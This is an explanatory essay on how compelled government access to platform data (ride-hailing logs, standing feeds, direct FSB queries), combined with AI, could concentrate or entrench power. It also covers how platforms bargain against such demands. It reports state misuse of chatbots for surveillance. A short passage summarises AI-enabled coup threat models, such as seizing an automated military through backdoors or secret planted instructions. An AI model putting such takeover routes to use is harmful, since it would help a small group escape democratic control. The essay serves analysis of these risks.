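# Compelled State Access to Platform Data and the Risk of AI-Enabled Power Concentration

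## State access to platform data and how it could concentrate power

Governments of every kind can require online companies to hand over records about their users. A detective can ask a ride-hailing firm where a suspect went on a given night, while Russia's security service can search such a firm's records itself at any hour. Large stores of these records used to be of limited use because somebody had to read them. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes them far easier to search, combine with other records and act on. Some observers fear that state access combined with AI will let a few people gain power and keep it. Others think that states get less data than the law suggests, or learn less from it, and some want more state access as a check on the companies.

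A platform is a company whose service connects many users and records what they do on it, such as a social network, a payment app or a ride-hailing service. *The Digital Dilemma* (Stockmann and Luo, 2025), a study of how China governs its internet companies, notes that platforms create value by "connecting" people, while other firms sell them a product. A platform needs the record of those connections to run its business, so it keeps the record whether or not an official ever asks for it.

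Compelled access means that a government obtains data from a company under a legal duty or a credible threat. The data may be personal data or system data. The OECD's *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities* (2022) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual". A list of one passenger's trips last month is personal data. System data describe how the company's own products work, such as the rule a ride-hailing app uses to assign rides to drivers.

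Power becomes concentrated when the ability to decide and enforce shifts into fewer hands, and fewer people can refuse or reverse it. Refusal matters most here, because getting a trip log from a company and making sense of it can take a detective, a judge, a company lawyer and an analyst, any of whom may refuse. Power becomes entrenched when a change makes those who hold it harder to remove. Xi Jinping's third term as China's president, which began in 2023, is an example unrelated to data. Stockmann and Luo recount that it broke an agreement among party leaders to step down after two consecutive terms. Power can concentrate without becoming entrenched, as when a prime minister takes emergency powers and then loses the next election.

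Oversight is the ability of courts, legislatures, regulators, auditors or the public to see and correct what a powerful body does. The OECD declaration, which 38 countries and the European Union adopted in December 2022, describes official oversight bodies that can obtain and review information, investigate, carry out audits and address breaches. Under the declaration, governments must protect these bodies from interference.

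### Forms of access

The narrowest form is a request about one person or a handful of people. According to Uber's *Law enforcement requests*, US authorities made 7,123 of these to the company in 2023, and Uber disclosed at least some data in 68% of cases, covering 11,470 users. Narrow does not mean harmless. Konttinen, Reiter and Dmitriev (2023), in *User X with driver Y traveled from point A to point B*, report that the Russian technology company Yandex gave the authorities a log of close to 100 taxi trips by the journalist Ivan Golunov, and that the log helped them fabricate a criminal case against Golunov in 2019. (Golunov once worked for Meduza, the outlet that published their report.)

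A bulk demand covers everyone who fits a description, or everyone on the platform, so it can reach far more people than a targeted one. The Washington Times (2016) reported that in the second half of 2015 Uber received 415 requests from US law enforcement and handed over records on 469 people. In the same six months, it gave local regulators details on about 12.2 million riders and drivers in response to 33 requests. That is roughly 370,000 people per regulator's request, compared with about one per police request. Uber complained at the time that regulators often sent blanket requests without explaining why they needed the information.

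Police and intelligence services make bulk demands too. Cate and Dempsey, in *Bulk Collection*, cite a secret US programme that collected records on every phone call in the country, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. A smaller, current version is the "tower dump", a demand for the records of every phone that connected to a given mobile mast in a given period. American courts have begun to resist these demands. According to Techdirt's *3rd party doctrine* coverage of August 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi has upheld a magistrate's rejection of four tower dump warrants because they cannot meet the constitutional requirement to specify whom or what the police will search.

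A standing feed transfers data on a schedule or continuously, without a new request each time. Democracies use these feeds too. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2021) requires the largest ride-hailing services to report every two weeks the time and place of each pickup and drop-off, the driver's licence number, the fare and the driver's pay. They must also send each vehicle's position at least every 60 seconds while it is available for hire. The penalty for a late file is $500 to $1,000 a day, up to $10,000. The commission wants the data to prevent driver fatigue and enforce minimum pay, and it does not require passengers' names. China's transport ministry went further in July 2022, when it ordered ride-hailing companies to keep their data on a government-controlled platform for at least two years, according to Ding's *China Tightens Grip on Ride-Hailing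 Platforms' Data Practices* (2022).

Direct query gives the state the broadest access, because officials search the company's database themselves. Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) gained such access to the data of Yandex's taxi service on 1 September 2023. Before that, Konttinen and colleagues write, the security services had to petition the company formally. Meduza's *FSB seeks 'constant remote access' to Russian taxi service databases* (2023) describes a draft that kept the older method for taxi firms outside a government register, which would have to answer individual requests within ten days, or three if urgent. A company that answers requests knows what officials asked for and can object, but under direct query it may not know whose data officials searched for or why. The Russian law also keeps the public from finding out by forbidding companies to disclose their cooperation,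 according to RFE/RL's *Law obliging taxi companies to share passenger travel data with security services* (2023).

Direct query also tends to give a state access to data from other countries held in the same database. Yandex stored foreign and Russian ride records together, with no "material or logical division" between them, so the FSB stood to gain access to the trips of Russians who had fled to Georgia or Kazakhstan. After the journalists asked about the plan, Finland's data protection authority ordered a three-month halt to transfers of user data to Russia. Yandex, which was still studying that order, told Konttinen and colleagues that Russian law did not apply to its international service and that foreign authorities would have to go through the Dutch authorities.

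States can also obtain the same data without compulsion. In March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel told a Senate committee that the bureau buys commercially available data. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this includes Americans' location data, which brokers gather through online advertising and the bureau can buy without a warrant. Patel's predecessor had given Congress a different account in 2023. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) argues that Congress should make federal agencies disclose what they buy and how they use it. Companies may also cooperate voluntarily, either by sharing data in an emergency, as US law lets Uber do, or by working for the state under contract, as Stockmann and Luo find that large Chinese platforms do when they help officials manage online opinion.

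Unlike compulsion, purchase and partnership allow the company to refuse, at least formally. This difference may matter little to the people whose data is shared, and their safeguards can be weaker because rules on warrants and approvals were developed for compelled access. The OECD declaration sets out seven principles for government access, but on purchased and volunteered data it only notes calls for further work. An assessment of a state's compulsory powers alone will therefore miss the data it buys.

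### From a legal power to control

Five steps separate a law that permits access from a government that controls people. The company collects the data, the state obtains them, someone links them to other records, software analyses the result, and officials act on it. In a hypothetical case, a government has banned rallies in the capital's main square and wants to know who is organising them. The country has one ride-hailing company, and the law lets the interior ministry demand its trip records.

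An attempt to trace organisers through ride data can fail before any official requests the data, because the platform may have no trip recorded under their names. They may have taken the metro, or a cousin may have booked the ride. Such failures are common in ordinary policing. Of the 2023 requests for which Uber disclosed nothing, the largest share (46%) failed because the account did not exist or did not hold the requested data.

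The company may then stall, go to court or refuse, even where the state looks overwhelming. *Didi Has Refused to Provide User Data to Authorities, Traffic Official Says* (Chen, 2018) quotes a transport official in the Chinese province of Guangdong who complained that Didi, the country's biggest ride-hailing platform, would not give regulators detailed information about its drivers and vehicles anywhere in China. Officials had to rely on road checks instead. The complaint came days after a Didi driver had murdered a passenger, and the official expected full access by the end of that year, so the refusal may only have delayed access. In June 2025, a Moscow court fined Yandex 10,000 rubles, roughly $125, for denying the FSB round-the-clock access to its smart home system and voice assistant, according to *FSB Seeks 24/7 Access to Yandex Smart Home System* (The Moscow Times, 2025). That fine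 is too small to worry a company of Yandex's size, so any real pressure to comply must come from somewhere else.

Suppose the invented company complies, and the ministry receives data on 20,000 accounts used for rides to the square on rally days. Each account consists of a phone number and a payment card. The ministry needs the residents' register to match these to names and addresses, but another ministry keeps the register in a data silo, a store that other agencies cannot readily use. Matching can also identify the wrong person, because some phone numbers have changed hands and some parents book rides for their children. But it can be very effective. Uber's *Regulatory requests* warns that anyone who holds pickup and drop-off points may be able to identify riders by matching them with public records, and that the techniques for doing so are becoming more accessible. Uber has an interest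 in handing over less data, but the warning is plausible because a pickup outside the same detached house every weekday morning, combined with an address register, usually gives a name.

The ministry can use AI to analyse the data, but because organisers are rare, most of the people it flags may be innocent. If 40 of the 20,000 passengers are organisers, and the software correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, it flags 36 organisers and 399 other people. Only about one flagged passenger in twelve is then an organiser. The ministry can raise the decision threshold, the score above which the software flags someone. If this reduces the share of innocent passengers flagged to 0.1%, false alarms fall to 20, but the software also misses perhaps half of the organisers.

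Someone has to make raw platform records usable before a state can act on them. Grigory Bakunov, a former chief technology officer of Yandex, told Konttinen and colleagues that the FSB could either take a finished report from the company or work through the "heap of raw data" itself, if it had enough specialists. Specialists were scarce in 2023. Software that does their work removes that limit and replaces some of the people who might have refused to do it.

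Finally, officials have to act on the 435 names. The police may lack the cells or the will to arrest everyone, a judge may release them all, or the rallies may continue under new organisers. But a poor analysis protects people only if someone is obliged to care about its errors. A government that mainly wants to frighten people can arrest the 399 along with the 36, and in Golunov's case the trip log was used to support a false accusation, which didn't require an accurate prediction.

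Even a chain that works from end to end does not always concentrate power. In 2018, for example, data from Yandex helped Russian police solve a contract killing ordered on the dark web. Whether a chain concentrates power depends on whose consent each step still requires and what the officials at the end of the chain are free to do.

### The ruler's information problem

A repressive ruler has a particular reason to want such data, because he does not know who is loyal. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observes that a dictator cannot tell whether the people worship him or only act as if they do because he commands it. Fear makes people hide their opinions, and the stronger the ruler grows, Wintrobe writes, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid".

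The conclusion is too quick, as Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, show with a simple model. Repression hides discontent, but it also makes it cheaper to crush a challenge, because the security forces are already on the payroll. In the model a popular ruler always receives public support. An unpopular one receives it with probability q, which rises with repression, since frightened people cheer too. If p is the chance, before anyone cheers, that the ruler is popular, then the chance that he is popular given that the crowd cheers is

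p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

If p is 40%, cheering raises the ruler's estimate of his popularity to 87% under mild repression, where q is 10%. Under harsh repression, where q is 90%, it raises the estimate only to 43%, so he learns almost nothing from the cheers.

The ruler's response depends on how repressive the regime is. Under mild repression, the opposition also believes the public's cheers and stays at home, so the ruler is safe without calling out his forces. Under very harsh repression, he calls them out whether or not a threat exists, because he loses little by doing so. He is in danger only when repression falls between these extremes and he was unlikely to be popular in the first place. He then gambles that the support is real, while his opponents gamble that it is not. Gehlbach and colleagues give Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania as an example. In late 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in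 Bucharest expecting applause, but the crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

Platform data could change this calculation, since they record what people read, buy and write to their friends as well as what they say in public. Stockmann and Luo hold that citizens' personal data ease the ruler's problem. In the model, the data help him if they lower q, the chance that a discontented population looks content. They lower q only to the extent that people behave on platforms as though he were not watching.

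### Where the views differ

People who have thought about how state access to platform data could concentrate power disagree about whether states actually get the data and whether AI makes it useful. Companies may withhold much of it for fear of losing their users. Even if a state obtains complete records, people may already be hiding what they think, so the AI would learn from behavior that doesn't reflect their real views.

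The effect on power also depends on who gains from the access and whether anyone outside the arrangement can check the result. A government that depends on a platform's engineers and servers may strengthen the company as well as itself, while a regulator with no access to a platform's data may leave the company accountable to no one. New York's taxi regulator and Russia's security service both hold detailed records of journeys. The New York commission published its rule in draft, invited comments and held a public hearing before adopting it, but a Russian taxi company is not allowed to tell its passengers that it cooperates with the security service.

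## The view that state access combined with AI concentrates power

A repressive ruler needs people to watch the population, pick out opponents and punish them, and any of these people may refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. Those who fear that AI will concentrate power argue that it can take over much of this work, and that platforms hold the data it needs. A ruler with a few thousand reliable staff could then do what used to take tens of thousands, and the public would lose the protection it had when staff could refuse to cooperate, which never depended on any law.

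### The people a ruler needs

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that modern states act in their citizens' interests largely because they need those citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Even in a democracy, tax collection relies on most people complying voluntarily, and the threat of an uprising or a coup discourages the worst abuses. Autocracies also depend on human officials at every level. If AI replaces people in many of these roles, the state will have less reason to act in their interests.

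Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that powerful AI would remove a limit on repression by autocracies. He writes that autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". The political scientist Rory Truex quotes Amodei's essay in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*

Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California San Diego, told Truex about a more mundane limit, the difficulty governments have had in recruiting, training and monitoring enough people to carry out surveillance. When she began studying online censorship, large numbers of people did most of the work by reading posts to see if they were objectionable. People who carry out surveillance also have their own interests, which creates what social scientists call a principal-agent problem.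 An informer may report a neighbour over a grudge, and a local official may hide unrest from the capital to protect their career. Software doesn't have these motives, so a ruler who uses it may get a more accurate account.

The argument therefore holds even if nobody ever refuses an order on principle, because a ruler still gains by using AI to replace staff who are slow, careless or self-interested.

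Some historical evidence suggests that technology changes how much leverage ordinary people have. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites van Noort's argument that manufacturing jobs made democracy more likely by making mass protest both more likely and harder to suppress. If factories helped democracy by making workers hard to ignore, a technology that makes them easier to ignore could harm it. This is only an analogy, but it shows why the argument does not depend on a ruler becoming more cruel.

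### From cheap monitoring to early detection

Bullock and colleagues write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are roughly in balance. If the state is too weak, it cannot keep order or protect rights, and if it is too strong, it suppresses everyone else. AGI could upset the balance in either direction.

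The path to an overly strong state begins with what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility. A government can regulate only what it can measure, so states keep registers of births and deaths and require companies to file accounts. Until recently, the cost of monitoring also limited what states could observe. Police usually watch camera footage only after someone reports a crime, but Bullock and colleagues note that an AI model could analyse it continuously. They expect cheaper monitoring to cover more of life and lead to stricter enforcement of existing laws.

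Bullock and colleagues give the example of a 2022 recall of Tesla's driving software, which could roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. This is illegal, but police rarely enforce the rule. Once software did the driving, the regulator could see every rolling stop and insisted on full compliance. Bullock and colleagues call this "perfect enforcement" and worry that it would make life oppressive for everybody. A ruler might prefer to enforce the rules selectively. Most people break some minor rule, on tax or parking or unlicensed gatherings, so a government that can detect every breach can choose whom to punish.

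Platform data reveal far more about people than cameras do. A camera shows that somebody crossed a square, while a platform may hold that person's messages, contacts, payments and journeys, already linked to an account and readable by software. These records become more useful when they are joined to others. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and found that centralising administrative data and reusing them for policing and political punishment helped enable authoritarian practices. Platform records could be added to these centralised data. If the state can query a platform directly, as Russia's FSB can with Yandex's taxi service, its software could search continuously without a company employee seeing the queries.

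The largest benefit to a ruler would be the chance to act before opposition grows. Roberts told Truex that China has shifted towards preemptive repression, in which the authorities collect data on people with a history of dissent and try to stop them before they act. A protest is easiest to stop when five people are discussing it, and arresting those five may achieve nothing once 50,000 people are in the street.

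A simple calculation shows why complete coverage matters so much. Suppose a group exchanges n messages that would reveal its plan. The state reads a share c of all messages and recognises a share r of the revealing ones it reads. The chance that the group escapes notice is

(1 − c × r)ⁿ.

A group that exchanges 50 such messages has about a 60% chance of escaping detection if human censors read one message in a hundred and never miss a revealing one. The chance falls to 0.5% if software reads every message but recognises only one revealing message in ten. The software is much less accurate than the censors, but it is more likely to catch the group because it reads a hundred times as many messages.

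The formula assumes that each message has an independent chance of being discovered. But a group that uses a code new to the software might get all 50 messages past it. The calculation also leaves out false alarms.

### The cost of reading everything

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read ordinary writing, a task that used to require people. If ten million people in a country each wrote 500 words a day in messages and posts, the state would have 5 billion words a day to read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the state would need about 41,700 readers working every day of the year. At an assumed wage of $20 a day, they would cost about $830,000 a day, or roughly $300 million a year.

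Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. At four thirds of a token per word, the whole country's daily output of 5 billion words comes to about 6.7 billion tokens. Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, in October 2025 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Reading the country's output with it would cost about $6,700 a day.

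The state would also have to pay for the model's instructions and answers. If each person's daily writing is submitted with 200 tokens of instructions on what to look for, and the model returns a 20-token verdict, the instructions add $2,000 a day and the verdicts add $1,000. The total is about $9,700 a day, or $3.5 million a year. The human readers would cost more than 80 times as much.

That comparison exaggerates the saving, because few governments would have hired 41,700 readers. Most would have read a sample or concentrated on known suspects. But a fairly poor government can now afford to read everything.

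Fewer staff also means fewer people who might expose the programme. If each person has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 98% with 41,700 readers and 0.5% with a staff of 50. The real difference is probably smaller, since an engineer who runs the whole system knows far more than a reader who sees a small part of it, and one person, Edward Snowden, was enough to reveal the American programme of collecting phone records. But a ruler can vet 50 people, pay them well and watch them closely, which is much harder with 41,700.

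Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that AI will necessarily make this work easier. She told Truex that the same models now generate much more text, so a government may have more to sort through. In the imaginary country, ten times as much text would raise the cost to at most $97,000 a day, still far less than human readers would cost for the original amount. Pan's concern therefore applies more to the quality of the results than to the price, because a real plan may be harder to find among machine-generated messages.

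The sum covers only the cost of reading the messages, not the cost of obtaining them or of employing people to check and act on the results. Obtaining the messages may be impossible if a platform encrypts them so that it cannot read them itself. If the model flags one person in a thousand, it produces 10,000 names a day. At five minutes per name, checking them takes about 104 full-time staff. If pairs of officers then visit everyone on the list, at four visits a day per pair, the state needs 5,000 officers.

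In this example, AI has cut the staff from about 46,700 to 5,100, but nearly all who remain are police. A state could also do nothing with the names. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study of a government model that correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed the firms did not exist, but the tax department responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the results.

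### Documented uses of language models

The public evidence that states use language models for monitoring comes mainly from the companies that sell the models. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) described a group of banned ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, whose users had written sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool and fixed errors in its code with ChatGPT. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), the promotional material described how the tool's findings could go to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad. The users also had ChatGPT analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests.

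GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that the operators claimed to be using the tool to send the Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West. They were writing sales pitches, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The tool ran on other developers' models, so ChatGPT helped to build and sell it but did not do the monitoring.

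OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes two later cases, both at the proposal stage. One user wanted help with project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe". The user said it was for a government client and would scan platforms including Facebook, TikTok and X for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government body had used it. The other user, probably connected to a government body, wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". These proposals show what people hoped to build or sell, and perhaps what they thought officials would buy.

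Some state-linked misuse of these models is covert influence, meaning an attempt to shape what people think, rather than surveillance. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) classes its case about China's "Cyber Special Operations" this way.

The strongest evidence appeared in September 2026 and comes from actual surveillance operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a chapter on surveillance whose cases include systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. The company found and stopped these operations between January and July, and they originated in China, Iran and west Africa, according to Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026). Those responsible included state-linked organisations, contractors working for states and commercial spyware companies. According to the summary of Anthropic's findings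 in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they used Claude both to build surveillance systems and to run them.

A case from Mali fits the argument about labour especially well. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a single consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to create a system for collecting the country's mobile data. The work had gone well beyond a proposal. Without AI, such a system might have needed a team of programmers, any of whom could have declined the job or talked about it. AI clearly reduced the labour needed to build the system, but the system does not by itself show that officials can find their opponents in the data.

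The users in the surveillance cases worked with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no use of its more powerful Fable or Mythos models except in one case of illicit copying. States therefore do not need to wait for AGI to build such systems. It is less clear whether today's models can do the rest of what Bullock and colleagues describe, such as judging who is about to organise a protest, because that is a different task from writing software for a security agency.

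Independent confirmation is scarce. Three researchers at Citizen Lab, which investigates digital threats to civil society, analysed the surveillance cases in October 2026 and urged AI companies to notify people, refuse such requests and preserve evidence. But *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* points out that every case they discussed came from Anthropic's own account, so their analysis does not corroborate that account.

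Company reports are also a poor guide to how common such surveillance is. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and does not present them as typical. A security agency that runs a model on its own computers does not appear in any American company's logs. The agencies with the best engineers are therefore the least likely to be caught, and the published cases probably overrepresent agencies that still need an American chatbot.

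State surveillance systems already use older kinds of AI. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform reportedly links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and continuously checks for behaviour the authorities regard as a sign of instability. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* notes that officials have sometimes intervened based on probabilistic results. Language models would let such a platform process what people write, as well as where they go and what they look like.

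### Enforcement without officers

One objection is that people still have to make the arrests. The imaginary country needed 5,000 officers to visit the people its software flagged, and those officers can refuse, warn their friends or join the protest. On this view, AI gives the state more information but doesn't make it stronger.

The usual reply is that many punishments no longer require an officer. Instead of arresting the 435 passengers it had flagged as possible organisers of banned rallies, the interior ministry could order the ride-hailing company to refuse them trips to the square and their banks to suspend their cards for the weekend. The company and the banks could do this with a few lines of code. No police officer would have to face the passengers, many of whom might take the block for a technical fault.

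Governments already automate parts of routine enforcement. Bullock and colleagues describe a system at the US tax authority that automatically opens audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low earners. The system selects them because their tax returns are simple enough for fixed rules to handle. The audits have fallen disproportionately on Black single mothers. Although these audits do not punish dissent, they show that an agency can start proceedings against large numbers of people without an official deciding to pursue each one, and that it may pick those who are easiest to process.

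Automated penalties could also provoke less resistance than arrests. Suspending a payment card, for example, affects one household and can be quickly reversed. Pan told Truex that China's strict COVID-19 lockdowns led to protests in 2022 because they disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. Pan is not sure there will be a backlash if surveillance harms only a small minority and most people notice less street crime.

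But someone whose account is blocked can still walk to the square and borrow cash from a friend. A careful organiser can also infer from the penalty that the state is watching. Blocking accounts works best where people can barely live without a few platforms, and even there a government eventually needs force against people who ignore the penalty. Human checkers might also slow the process, though perhaps not by much. Sania and colleagues found that weak compliance by the people who used the AI systems could make human oversight meaningless. A checker who has five minutes per name, and whose supervisor counts how many names they finish, will probably approve most of them.

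Some writers think AI will eventually supply the force as well. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), even dictators now rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings. A dictator with an army and police force of robots and drones, designed to obey every order, would no longer need that coalition. Such a force would fully answer the objection, but nothing in the documented language-model cases comes close to it. The automated penalty is a much smaller step from what governments and companies can already do.

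Automated forces are also central to the literature on AI-enabled coups, which includes work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on whether a small group could use AI to seize power. Someone might take over a country's automated military through political subversion, a cyberattack, a backdoor or secret instructions that an insider planted in the software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a group outside government might build a new automated force.

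Platform data would be of limited help in such a coup. A group trying to capture a presidential palace in one night needs control of weapons, which records of taxi journeys would not provide. The data is far more useful to a leader already in office who spends ten years weakening rivals, because it can show whom they meet and who pays them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilians could lose control of the state, distinguishes the consolidation of power from a coup and considers consolidation probably more plausible. Consolidation can happen while officials keep their titles and continue to sign documents.

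### Who can still refuse

A ruler who replaces people with AI takes on new dependencies. Rulers have always needed and feared their security forces, because a force strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove him. Some divide their forces so that no single commander can seize power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that AI changes this problem but doesn't remove it, because the state becomes more capable but its leader depends on AI agents and the companies that provide them.

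Those companies can refuse, as a reluctant censor or programmer might once have done. OpenAI and Anthropic did so when they banned the accounts described above. Pan told Truex that American companies could cut off a government that used their models for surveillance, and that a government using Chinese models would be exposed to a change of policy in Beijing. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that even the US government can meet resistance from a supplier.

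This check is weak against a state that can run its own model. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them. Pan sees this as good for Chinese citizens, who can remove political restrictions from a model and use it for their own purposes. But a security ministry can download the same model, and no company can then switch it off.

When a provider keeps control, the power to refuse still passes from thousands of people to a few executives. The ruler may end up weaker than he hoped and the company stronger. This is a reason to doubt that rulers will gain the most, but it is little evidence that power will remain widely spread.

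The same mechanism could operate in a democracy. Sania and colleagues found features that enable authoritarian practices in systems from both democratic and autocratic countries. Systems run by central security agencies often escaped formal oversight. Fragmented systems did too, because they divided responsibility among so many bodies that nobody was clearly accountable. Keeping data in silos may therefore slow a government down without making anyone answer for what it does. Bullock and colleagues fear that government use of AGI will let very few people make decisions unless somebody deliberately designs it to spread control.

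AI also helps the people the state is watching. Roberts suggested to Truex that citizens could use it to search millions of government documents for evidence of corruption, a task that once required an organisation with staff. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", in which people use AI to disguise their finances, communications and identities while governments use it to see through the disguise. They think the greater danger may be a government too weak to govern if citizens and private groups adopt AI faster than the state does.

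The outcome of that race depends partly on access to data. An activist and a security ministry can use the same model, but only the ministry can order a ride-hailing company to hand over records of someone's journeys.

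## The view that platforms and users limit what the state obtains

A state that orders a platform to hand over records does not always get them. In *Governing Digital China* (2025), which draws on more than ten years of research, Stockmann and Luo argue that even in China the largest platforms can bargain with the state and sometimes refuse its demands. They attribute this to officials needing the companies' help and the companies needing their users. If they are right, a state's legal powers are a poor guide to the data it obtains.

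### Command and control, and an alternative

Stockmann and Luo think most accounts of the Chinese internet overestimate the state. These accounts describe what Stockmann and Luo call command and control, in which the party leadership decides, the platforms carry out its orders and users put up with the result. Newspapers compare the system to Big Brother in George Orwell's *1984*, and scholars mostly describe companies as instruments of the state. Stockmann and Luo argue that officials want a growing digital economy as well as political stability, but do not know how to build an app that hundreds of millions of people will enjoy using.

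Their alternative is popular corporatism, in which the state, the large platforms and the users all influence one another. "Popular" refers to the limits that users set. The state is still the strongest of the three and can use force and money to get its way. In *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with both authors, Luo compares the system to a car that the government drives while companies and citizens give feedback from the passenger seats.

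A platform can gain influence as a "consultant", by giving officials expertise, infrastructure, data or access to an audience. It can also become an "insider", which takes over part of the work of governing for payment. Stockmann's example is a government body that wants to advertise the party's achievements in Fujian province. Sina, which runs the microblogging service Weibo, can advise the officials on what works online. If they then hire Sina to run the campaign, Sina's staff will shape much of what the public sees. Stockmann told Hendrix that the partnership is, at its core, one in which government bodies have become clients of the technology companies.

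Users have influence because they can use a platform less. The point at which they do so, their "bottom line", depends on privacy, data security, access to information and how much they like using the service. Users who reach it may stop posting about politics or move to another platform. Losing one user does not affect a company as large as Tencent, so only the preferences of large groups influence its dealings with the state.

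### Why a platform might refuse

Stockmann and Luo, in *Popular Corporatism* (2025), trace platform companies' bargaining power to the data that users produce. If officials demand those data for political purposes and users find out, some will post less or leave, and the company will lose revenue and some of the data that made it useful to the state. The company therefore has a reason to refuse, and it has some power to do so because officials depend on its engineers and audience. Officials also have a reason to give way, since an abandoned platform produces neither growth nor information.

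The company's choice can be written as a comparison of costs. Suppose it has N users who each bring in revenue R a year. If they learned that it had shared their data, a share d of them would leave, and the chance that they learn of it is q. A company that cares only about money refuses when

q × d × N × R > F,

where F is the penalty it expects for refusing. Take an invented platform with 100 million users worth $20 a year each, of whom 5% would leave. If there is an even chance that the transfer becomes public, complying costs the company an expected $50 million in the first year. It would rather pay a fine of $10 million, but it would give in to a threat of $1 billion.

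Secrecy, like a larger threat, makes a company more likely to comply. If the state can reduce the chance of discovery to 1%, the expected cost of complying falls to $1 million, and the company will hand over the data to avoid even the $10 million fine. By this reasoning, Russia's ban on disclosing cooperation with the security service would also weaken a company's motive to resist.

The risk of losing customers also gives platforms less reason to resist requests about individuals than to resist bulk demands and standing feeds. If the police ask for one labour organiser's messages, hardly any other users will leave, even if they hear about it. A demand for everybody's payment history could drive away millions. Yet a repressive government can do a great deal of harm with requests about individuals.

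Chinese platforms have used the commercial argument themselves. *From censor to blogger* (2020), by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that platforms had not fully carried out the state's controls on social media. They said they could make a profit only if they let users stay anonymous and offered them a wide variety of information. Companies have reason to exaggerate the cost of rules they dislike, but MERICS reports that the government did stop relying on control and censorship alone and began to use social media to communicate. By the end of 2014, it had more than 100,000 official accounts on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, and state bodies and their representatives had 180,000 on Weibo.

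### Surveys, interviews and procurement notices

Chinese platforms are reluctant to share personal data with researchers, so Stockmann and Luo relied on surveys to study users. Other researchers ran the China Survey of 2008, which reached 3,989 people with a response rate of 72%. Stockmann and Luo designed the China Internet Survey of 2018 to be comparable, and it reached 3,144 people with a response rate of 67.1%. Interviewers questioned respondents in person, and both surveys selected people by location rather than from official lists of residents, which leave out many migrant workers. About 1,600 people in the 2018 sample used the internet. In a simple random sample of that size, a figure of 50% has a margin of error of about two and a half points, and figures near 0% or 100% have a smaller one.

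Fear can distort survey answers too, so the authors asked some questions indirectly. For example, to find out who had got around China's internet firewall, they listed websites, including some blocked ones, and asked people which they had used. They also asked why "other people" might be careful in political discussions. They still had to revise the questionnaire three times as the political climate changed.

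Stockmann and Luo give three reasons to trust the survey answers. They based the questions on earlier interviews with users, whose trust is easier to win in open conversation. Few people skipped questions in these surveys, and earlier research found that Chinese respondents tend to skip questions that worry them. Respondents also readily reported taking part in political discussion, which frightened people would be unlikely to do. These reasons are fairly convincing for the average user. But the 2018 survey left out Tibet and Xinjiang, where people have the most to fear from surveillance, so it cannot show whether groups such as Uyghurs have any bottom line that a platform would respect.

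The researchers spoke to 92 users in those early interviews, in 2015 and 2016. In 2015 they also interviewed 20 experts about the companies. These were academics and product managers at firms including Tencent, Sina and the search company Baidu. In 2022 they had background conversations with three current and former employees of Alibaba, the e-commerce group behind the payment app Alipay.

For *The Role of Companies in Social Media Governance* (2025), Stockmann and Luo also collected procurement notices, which are public records of what a government body buys, from whom and why. Some of these name Tencent, Sina, Alibaba or Baidu as the only qualified supplier. In the notices, officials said they relied on Tencent and Sina to manage public opinion online because no other company had the necessary expertise and resources.

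A procurement notice is good evidence that the state bought something and that officials had to justify the choice of supplier. It is weaker evidence that the state depends on that supplier, because an official who wants to avoid a competitive tender also has a reason to write that only one company qualifies. It also doesn't show what the company refused to provide. Stockmann and Luo acknowledge that they couldn't observe the user data that platforms analyse or the conversations between companies and political leaders. Instead, they worked out what they would expect to see if companies had bargaining power and looked for it in the available evidence.

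### What users will tolerate

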